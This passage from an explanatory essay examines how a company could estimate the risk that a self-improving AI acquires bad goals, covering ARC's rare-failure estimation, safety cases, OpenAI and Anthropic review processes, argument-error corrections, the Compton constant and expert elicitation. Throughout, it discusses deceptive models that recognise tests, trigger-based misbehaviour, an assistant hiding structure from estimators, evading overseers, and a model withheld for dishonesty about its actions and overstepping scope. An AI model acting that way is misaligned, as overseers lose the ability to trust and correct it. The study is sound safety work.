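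They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their estimates of the highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A warning would matter most when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Answers to such questions may also differ from what the model would do on a real task.

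The method works only if the behaviour has a measurable probability in the tests. If the assistant recognises every test and behaves well, the ten highest probabilities don't show how it would behave elsewhere. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They think longer forecasts should work, but testing them was too expensive.

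### Independence until a reason appears

ARC's longer-term approach uses heuristic arguments, which assume that quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu developed the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022).

Suppose that the assistant disables the controls only when two conditions hold inside its network, and that each holds for 1 input in 1,000. If nothing is known to connect them, the estimate is

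0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Then an analyst notices that both conditions depend on an earlier signal, which is active during maintenance work. When the first condition holds, the second holds a tenth of the time. The estimate becomes

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Without any information about the connection, the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.001.

Here, ordinary testing would reveal the connection, because in a million tests both conditions would hold about 100 times instead of once. With rarer conditions, the evidence has to come from the structure of the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that needs three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysts can show that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating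 the three probabilities takes about 3 million samples, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

Wrongly assuming that events are independent can make a probability estimate disastrously inaccurate. ARC illustrates the problem with logical formulas made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Random values satisfy each clause with probability 7/8, so 100 independent clauses would all hold with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. But if every clause includes "x is true", they all hold whenever x is true, so the real probability is at least one half.

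ARC accepts that calculating such probabilities accurately is intractable in general. It hopes that a badly wrong estimate always has a discoverable reason, like the repeated x. The training process must have used whatever information makes a trained network different from a random one. ARC wants to collect that information during training and use it to keep correcting the estimate.

It calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a rough argument puts its failure rate at zero, and it then fails on all 100 inputs checked. A sampler would infer that it nearly always fails. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 known failures and put the rate at about 1 in 10,000 until it had a structural explanation for them. This caution is useful with a network that may behave well only on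 tests. But a low estimate may just mean nobody has found the explanation, so the company could not use it as an upper limit.

### ARC's results so far

ARC illustrates its approach with a method that fits a distribution to each layer of a network in turn. It chose this method because it is easy to explain, but considers it fundamentally flawed. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next calculates it again and checks that the two agree. The two answers always agree, but an estimator that keeps no record of how the first was calculated treats them as separate coin tosses and gives a probability of 0.5 that they agree.

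According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the programme, ARC's team has moved to theoretical work on simpler models, including networks with random parameters. The team is now working towards the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time, if it has a suitable explanation of the network's structure. In one version, a program builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training itself.

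An estimator that only matched the accuracy of sampling would not be good enough for rare failures. If the true failure rate is one in a billion, an estimate from a million samples has a typical error of about 30 times that rate. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure for it to use, but this is a hope and not part of the conjecture.

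In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported a mechanistic algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating how often a random point satisfies a set of random linear conditions. It extended the method to random logical formulas, among other problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal account by an ARC researcher, describes an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks. The algorithm tracks averages, variances and more detailed statistics from layer to layer, and estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling. This result holds on average over random parameters, for inputs that follow a bell curve. Parulekar and Liu describe related work from 2026 in which such algorithms also beat sampling on some rare events in wide random networks. ARC has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its algorithms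 for random networks.

Extending these results to trained networks requires finding the structure that training adds. The ARC researcher says that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls the programme an ambitious bet.

### From these networks to a seed AI

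Wu and Hilton tested language models with at most four layers and defined a failure as a single token. Jones and colleagues used commercial Claude models, but mostly measured the probability of a short, fixed answer. The assistant's failures could involve hundreds of actions, each harmless in isolation. Wu and Hilton point out that a formal definition can still cover complicated behaviour, for instance by using another model's judgement of whether some code contains bugs, but then the estimator has to analyse that model too.

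The catastrophe detector also needs a formal specification of harm. ARC suggests using a weaker, trusted AI as the detector, with extra time and the ability to question the stronger one. If it recognises only one catastrophe in 1,000, the risk estimate will be far too low but may still distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. A deceptive model could look perfectly safe, however, if it knows of a catastrophe that the detector can never recognise. False alarms could also hide the difference between the models if they are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes.

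Even with a perfect detector, the estimate holds only for the assumed distribution of inputs. ARC describes a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it receives an input its testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. If the solution is a 128-bit number, a random guess has about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of being right. The estimated risk would be about that small, even if somebody was certain to publish the solution next year. ARC hopes eventually to include in the estimate all the information the model has about its future inputs, but it has no method for doing so.

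These methods estimate how often one fixed network fails on random inputs, but the company's loss rate is the probability that a self-modification produces a network with the wrong goals. To estimate the loss rate directly, the company would have to analyse the process that proposes and trains new versions, which is far larger than any one network. It could instead use these methods to estimate each new version's rate of catastrophe and reject any version whose estimate is too high. That would take 1,000 estimates, one for each change. If it accepted only versions with an estimated rate of one in a billion per task, and each did 1,000 tasks, the total risk would be about 0.001, or about 0.01 if the estimates were all ten times too low.

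The company would also need to watch each version being trained. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its behaviour. ARC's researcher concludes that analysing a finished network could be hopeless in the worst case, and that the estimator must record structure as training creates it. The company's assistant writes the training code for its successor, so it could hide structure from the estimator before anyone had a network to examine.

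## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The company may now have a review of its specification, a proof or a gate for self-modifications, thousands of clean tests and an estimate of rare failures. Each covers a different part of the risk, and some rest on the same assumptions. People in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

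### From the top claim to the evidence

The company first has to decide what its safety case covers. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, writes that engineers begin by drawing a system boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for. If the boundary is too tight, some risks they could have controlled go unaddressed, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for risks they can't control. They then describe the conditions in which the system should be safe, usually assuming that people will use it as intended.

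These choices are harder for a seed AI. Its boundary has to include successors that don't exist yet, and its conditions of use will change as it becomes more capable. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, the same ones that theorists of goal-directed agents study.

The company's top claim could be that the assistant meets the target set earlier, a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of being unfriendly by the 1,000th accepted change. The company divides this claim into sub-claims, and divides those further until each is narrow enough to check against evidence.

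| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | Reviewers search for ways to follow it and still do harm | They may miss one, such as working around the reviewers |
| The first version has acquired the specified goals | Clean tests and estimates of rare failures | The model may recognise the tests |
| Accepted changes leave those goals intact | A proof, or a gate with measured error rates | The proof's definitions may not fit the real system, and a gate's error rates may rise |

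If the top claim were instead that running the assistant will not cause serious harm, the company could add a branch for containment and monitoring.

Evidence supports a claim only through an argument. Suppose the company has 30,000 clean tests and claims that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. To support that claim with those tests, it has to argue that the tests were independent, that they resembled real work and that its checks would have caught every failure. Each of these is a further claim that needs its own evidence. Safety engineers often draw the whole argument as a diagram so that a critic can see which step to challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a published AI safety case that left out such a step, attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyber-attack.

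Sub-claims can also depend on one another. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside assessor, test four sub-claims about subversion. The blogger thezvi lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If that reasoning would not be detectable, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence of safety, because nobody would have noticed an attempt.

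### What AI developers borrowed

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems later adopted them. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for advanced AI. They defined a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if deployed in a particular setting. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then wrote example arguments based on inability and control.

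An argument from inability works poorly for a seed AI, because the system is designed to gain abilities. The argument might hold for the first version but fail for the tenth.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize Clymer and colleagues' framework for covering too little of a system's life. It concentrates on decisions about deployment, although Clymer and colleagues thought developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. A developer who follows it argues that a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing what happens when a bird hits it is one step among many. A full case for an AI system would begin before training, with the choice of data and architecture, and continue until the developer retired the system.

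Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They warn against "paper safety", in which people write a case to approve a decision they have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a proper safety case is for.

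The point about timing is especially strong for a seed AI, because it would already have influenced its successor by the time it was released. The comparison with aircraft is less helpful because nobody can estimate how much a given choice of training data lowers the chance of bad goals, whereas an engineer can roughly estimate how much a thicker blade lowers the chance of failure. Good records of training choices would make the company's case easier to check, but they would not supply the theory needed to make that estimate.

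### OpenAI's guidelines and reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The guidelines cover several kinds of evidence and procedure:

- **Training.** People and AI agents review the training data, and developers adjust the automatic graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments.
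- **Alignment.** Developers measure how the model behaves, including under worst-case tests. They track whether it recognises tests and set thresholds that block the run.
- **Containment and monitoring.** Both form part of the documentation.
- **Dissent and approval.** Staff write pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist give their approval.
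- **Remaining risk and incidents.** Developers record the risks that are left, keep the ability to pause or roll back the run, and investigate misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Unlike an aircraft, which stays much the same after engineers have analysed it, a more capable model may behave in ways that no test of its predecessor could have revealed.

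In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judges that the full list would be far ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is wary of enumerating the remaining risks, and a list, like a fault tree, contains only what somebody thought of. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. If a sandbox blocked 30 forbidden attempts in 30,000 tasks, the company would have no harm to report, but the assistant would have tried something forbidden in one task in 1,000. Leaving out the blocked attempts would wrongly treat the sandbox's success as evidence that the assistant's goals are safe.

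The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to other people and organisations. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the reviewers assess whether all the protections together are sufficient for its capabilities and access.

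During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on containment and monitoring. As the model gains access to more of the world, the safety case has to rest more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training than it used to. This is closer to the continuous case that Feakins and colleagues want, though whether the evidence is "sufficient" is still a judgement and not a probability.

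OpenAI itself makes that judgement. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group consists of leaders from across the company and makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

Such reviews can stop a model's release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it was honest about its own actions and stayed within its authorised scope. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted and whose faults were less visible.

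Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared standards under which companies would show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passed each set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. It would set them mainly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A seed AI that improved in those ways might therefore become much more capable without triggering a new review, unless the other evaluations detected the improvement.

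### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose the company's safety case concludes that the risk is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this figure is the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. While examining claims that particle accelerators could not destroy the Earth, they developed a correction for the chance that the argument is flawed.

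Let X be the bad outcome, here that the assistant becomes unfriendly, and let A mean that the argument is sound.

1. The argument is either sound or not, so X can happen in two ways that never overlap: P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).
2. The probability of two things together is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. So P(X and A) = P(X|A)P(A), and P(X and not A) = P(X|not A)P(not A).
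3. Putting these together gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Now let the chance that the argument is wrong be 1%, and the risk if it is wrong be 10%. The result is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001.

The risk is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure in the safety case and the most the company will tolerate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the company refined its argument until the claimed risk was one in a billion, or even zero.

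The correction barely changes a high estimate. With the same inputs, a claimed risk of 0.15 falls to 0.1495, because doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. But when the claimed risk is one in a million, nearly any other value is higher, so doubt raises the estimate.

Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. There are plausible ways for a seed AI to do harm. Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. In the company's case, a reader who was 90% sure that the correction was a mistake would still estimate the risk at about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the claimed risk.

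### Where the inputs could come from

Retractions give a rough starting point for P(not A). Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a lower bound. An estimate of 1% is therefore not especially pessimistic for a long argument about a new technology.

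Assessors can also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's heat left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, and he put the planet's age at only 20 to 40 million years. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of one lithium isotope. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculations can also be wrong, even when lives depend on them. Hospital studies suggest that staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

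Small chances of error add up over a long argument. One influential safety analysis of an American accelerator needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the claimed risk. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

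The company could record how often reviewers find serious flaws in its earlier safety cases, but this record would grow slowly. By the 3/n rule, even 100 cases with no serious flaws found would only support an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious flaws, and reviewers may have missed some.

P(X|not A) is harder to estimate. A reasonable first guess is the risk the company would have assigned without the argument. For goal loss over 1,000 changes, that was 0.095, close to the 10% used above. The true value could be higher, because a search for high-scoring rewrites might favor ones that exploit the flaw, or because one mistake suggests that the company misunderstands other things. It could also be lower, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

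*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such rough numbers, because people who must make a decision have to use whatever expert judgement they have. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. The company can at least check how much the total depends on its guesses. If P(not A) lies between 0.001 and 0.1, and P(X|not A) between 0.01 and 0.5, the total runs from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 20. That range is too wide to support a precise figure, but even its lowest value is about 11 times the claimed risk.

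A second argument can reduce the total risk if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. For example, to show that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, physicists argued that any small black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so would already have left traces of damage elsewhere, and that old stars would not exist if the dangerous kind were possible. If the company had two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, both would fail 1 time in 10,000, and the total risk would drop to about 1 in 90,000. If the second failed in 30% of the cases where the first did, the total risk would be about 1 in 3,300. A proof and a test suite that use the same faulty definition of "the same goals" could easily fail together.

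### The worked example with a proof

In the original three-part example, the specification was wrong with probability 0.05, the system failed to acquire it with probability 0.10, and it lost the right goals with probability 0.095. The total was about 0.23. Suppose the company now obtains a proof that accepted changes preserve the assistant's goals, and careful checking brings the chance of a flaw down to 2%. If the proof is sound, the assistant keeps its goals. If it is flawed, the ordinary loss rate applies. The correction for argument error gives the new probability of losing the goals:

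0 × 0.98 + 0.095 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0019.

The total is then

1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.9981) ≈ 0.147.

| Situation | Probability of unfriendliness |
|---|---:|
| No proof | 0.226 |
| Proof with a 2% chance of a flaw | 0.147 |
| Proof with a 0.2% chance of a flaw | 0.145 |
| Perfect proof | 0.145 |
| 2% proof, and half the chance of a wrong specification | 0.124 |
| 2% proof, and half the chance of failed acquisition | 0.099 |

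More work on the proof would barely lower the total risk, because goal loss now contributes only about 0.0016 to it. Halving the chance of failed acquisition would lower the total about 30 times as much as perfecting the proof. If a flaw made the loss of goals certain, the total would be 0.162. Perfecting the proof would then lower the risk more, but only to 0.145.

The 2% is a guess, and it may be far too low for a proof that only people have checked. Gwern reports in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that an editor of *Mathematical Reviews* said most new results were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. Gwern calls this kind of evidence anecdotal. If half of all such proofs were flawed and the ordinary loss rate applied whenever one was, the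 total would be 0.186. If only one in ten of those flawed proofs had a false theorem, the total would be 0.149. Mathematicians' record is not evidence about whether the proof's definitions fit the real assistant.

The proof would matter again if the company made great progress on the other two parts, because a 0.0019 chance of losing the goals is by itself nearly twice the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. If the company divided that tolerance equally among the three parts, each could contribute about 0.00033. The chance of a flaw in the proof would then have to fall about sixfold, to 0.35%, the chance of a wrong specification 150-fold, and the chance of failed acquisition 300-fold.

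## Expert review and its reliability

Even with a proof that accepted changes preserve the assistant's goals, the company's risk estimate depends mainly on the chance that the specification is wrong and the chance that the assistant fails to acquire it. No proof or gate covers either failure, and passed tests are useful evidence only if the assistant did not recognise them as tests. Someone has to judge how likely these failures are, and someone else has to decide how much to trust that judgement.

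### Experiments that physicists judged in advance

In 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist working on the first atomic bomb, raised the possibility that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others soon calculated that it would not. The best-known written analysis is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, or LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from 1946, a year after the first explosions, and also considers much larger bombs.

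1. Assume that a bomb has already made a region of air hot enough for nitrogen to fuse.
2. Estimate how fast fusion would add energy, using assumptions that favour the reaction.
3. Calculate how fast the region would lose energy as radiation.
4. If the loss is greater than the gain at every temperature, the region cools and the reaction dies out.

The loss was always greater, although the margin narrowed at very high temperatures. Konopinski and colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

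LA-602 gives no probability of disaster. The number people usually cite comes from Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Bethe later objected that there had never been any chance, because the reaction was impossible. Compton's figure is best read as a level of risk he would tolerate.

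CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published safety reviews of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. Most of the five physicists who wrote the second review worked for CERN, and a committee of outside scientists then examined it. The physicists' main evidence came from cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider's collisions. They calculated that the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times. A critic could object that anything a cosmic ray creates flies straight through the planet, whereas a product of two colliding beams might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists therefore also needed to cite the survival of old, dense stars, which would stop even the fast products.

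These questions were easier than the company's. Everyone agreed on what would count as a disaster. The air and the colliding particles obeyed laws that physicists had tested elsewhere, and they would behave the same whether or not anyone was studying them. Collisions like the collider's had also occurred naturally for billions of years, while no natural record exists of machines that redesign themselves. And although CERN's reviewers depended on CERN, any physicist could check their argument against public data.

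Even so, experts could go wrong. Eight years after LA-602, American weapon designers badly underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, proposed in May 2025 that AI companies follow Compton's example by calculating and publishing a "Compton constant", the probability that a vastly more capable AI escapes human control. His own estimate was about 90%. He told *The Guardian* that it was not enough for companies to feel good about their systems. If several companies calculated the probability, he thought, this would create political pressure for shared safety rules.

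The calculations behind it are in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker system that tries to catch misconduct and a stronger one that tries to avoid being caught. Language models played four such games. In one, a model hides a flaw in code and another model looks for it.

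The results gave each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. Under this system, a player whose rating is d points higher than its opponent's wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 rating points means ten wins in eleven games. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating each model's rating in the games to its general ability, and used the lines to predict the results of contests between systems further apart in ability.

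A weak overseer could check a slightly stronger system, which could then check the next, and so on up to the strongest, but oversight has to succeed at every step. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability and loses one point of that advantage for every point by which the other system is more capable. Suppose also that a company wants to oversee a system 400 points more capable than its trusted one.

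| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Two steps are better than one, but with four the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Engels and colleagues looked for the best number of steps in each of their games. At a gap of 400 points, the success rate was about 52% in a debating game and 9% to 14% in the other three, and it fell further at larger gaps.

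Those three games have failure rates close to Tegmark's 90%, but they do not establish it. The games assume a stronger system that works against its overseer, so they do not measure how often a design produces such a system. Their failure rates also depend on the rules the designers chose. With the company's 0.147 chance that the assistant is unfriendly and a 0.9 chance that an unfriendly assistant defeats oversight, the chance of escape would be about 0.13. Most of the work in estimating a Compton constant for a particular design would go into finding the chance that the design is unfriendly.

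Tegmark's proposal is still useful if companies publish the calculation as well as the result. Two companies that reported 1% and 60% would then have to explain which step they disagreed about.

### Review boards

A company could publish a high risk estimate and still run the system. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed that outside boards review research before it began, as boards already do for medical experiments on people. AI experts would decide whether each proposal concerned an ordinary system for a limited task or might lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities across nearly all fields. Research of the second kind could lose its funding or be partly or completely banned, possibly with an exception for work on safety and control.

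The board's first decision would be hard to make now. A proposal for an assistant that repairs faulty software looks limited in scope, but the company's trouble began when that assistant started to train its own successors. A board would have to review the system again whenever its abilities or permissions changed. Much of medical boards' power also comes from hospitals and public funders requiring their approval. A company that pays for its own research can ignore a board unless the law gives the board authority.

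Approval is also different from an estimate of the risk. Nine members who vote to let a run proceed may each think the risk is 1 in 10,000, or may each think it is 1 in 20 and worth taking. The vote is more informative if the board must also record each member's estimate.

### Asking experts for a number

There are several established methods for collecting such beliefs. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, uses repeated rounds of anonymous answers. The more recent IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds open discussion between rounds. A panel could address the company's question as follows.

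1. The organisers write down the event, the period, the conditions of use and any assumptions about earlier steps. Every reviewer receives the same evidence.
2. Each reviewer privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, with written reasons.
3. The organisers circulate the answers without names.
4. The reviewers discuss their differences. They look for evidence that some had missed and for places where they had understood the question differently, and nobody has to reach agreement.
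5. Each reviewer privately makes a second estimate.
6. The organisers combine the second estimates and publish the spread.

The private first round matters because people tend to move towards the first number they hear, especially if it comes from someone senior. Five similar answers may then reflect only one person's judgement.

Combining the answers takes some care. Suppose five reviewers estimate the chance that the assistant fails to acquire a correct specification at 0.001, 0.005, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40.

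| Way of combining the estimates | Result |
|---|---:|
| Median | 0.020 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.023 |
| Average | 0.105 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The geometric mean of the five reviewers' odds is the fifth root of their product. It is close to the median here, whereas the average is about five times higher because the most worried reviewer contributes most of it. If the company thinks one of the five understands the problem but cannot tell which, it should use the average. The median would hardly change even if the most worried reviewer said 0.9. So the company has to choose the method before it sees the answers, for the same reason it has to choose its tolerable level of risk beforehand.

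### How far experts differ

Estimates of the risk from AI can vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated various threats to humanity. About half were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events over months or a few years. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The gap barely closed, even though participants spent months exchanging arguments and were rewarded for being persuasive.

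The Institute tried again with a smaller group in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for observations that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170.

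The two groups' medians were much closer, at about 40% and 30%, when the question covered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which estimates without dates would have hidden. This also suggests that the company could get more agreement by asking reviewers about the next 1,000 accepted changes than about the distant future, although they would still have to agree on what those changes could do.

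Specialists and superforecasters have also both underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which the median superforecaster had expected in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the specialists. The specialists were more accurate, but forecasters' short-term accuracy was not correlated with their views about extinction, so it could not be used to decide whose long-term estimate to believe.

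People who study AI companies closely have also underestimated how much AI research is speeding up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team did not expect to find the substantial acceleration at Anthropic that it reported in November 2026, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A panel of such people would have agreed on a forecast that was too low.

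### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's outside review of Anthropic's risk arguments began with a pilot, reported in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would miss. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

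In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The next review, by METR (2026), agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the basis of the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

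That result is useful, and a vote would have concealed it. A correct conclusion supported by a bad argument gives little protection next time, when the model is stronger and the same argument may lead to the wrong answer.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed two sections of the risk report and had very different levels of access for each.

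| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Review of the research automation section and separate assessment of acceleration, 5 November | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact information that was not public |
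| Embedded team, announced on 15 October | Access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Can require narrow redactions but has no veto over findings on risk |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions and did not use its veto. METR changed some wording and clarified some points after the company's comments, but kept its conclusions. The three reviewers had no independent view of the models' training or records, so they could find a gap in Anthropic's reasoning more easily than a fact the company had left out. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

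Four METR researchers did the November work and sent the company a report of about 100 pages. METR judged that the July models posed little risk but might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, and it said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration under way, as ETV Bharat reported.

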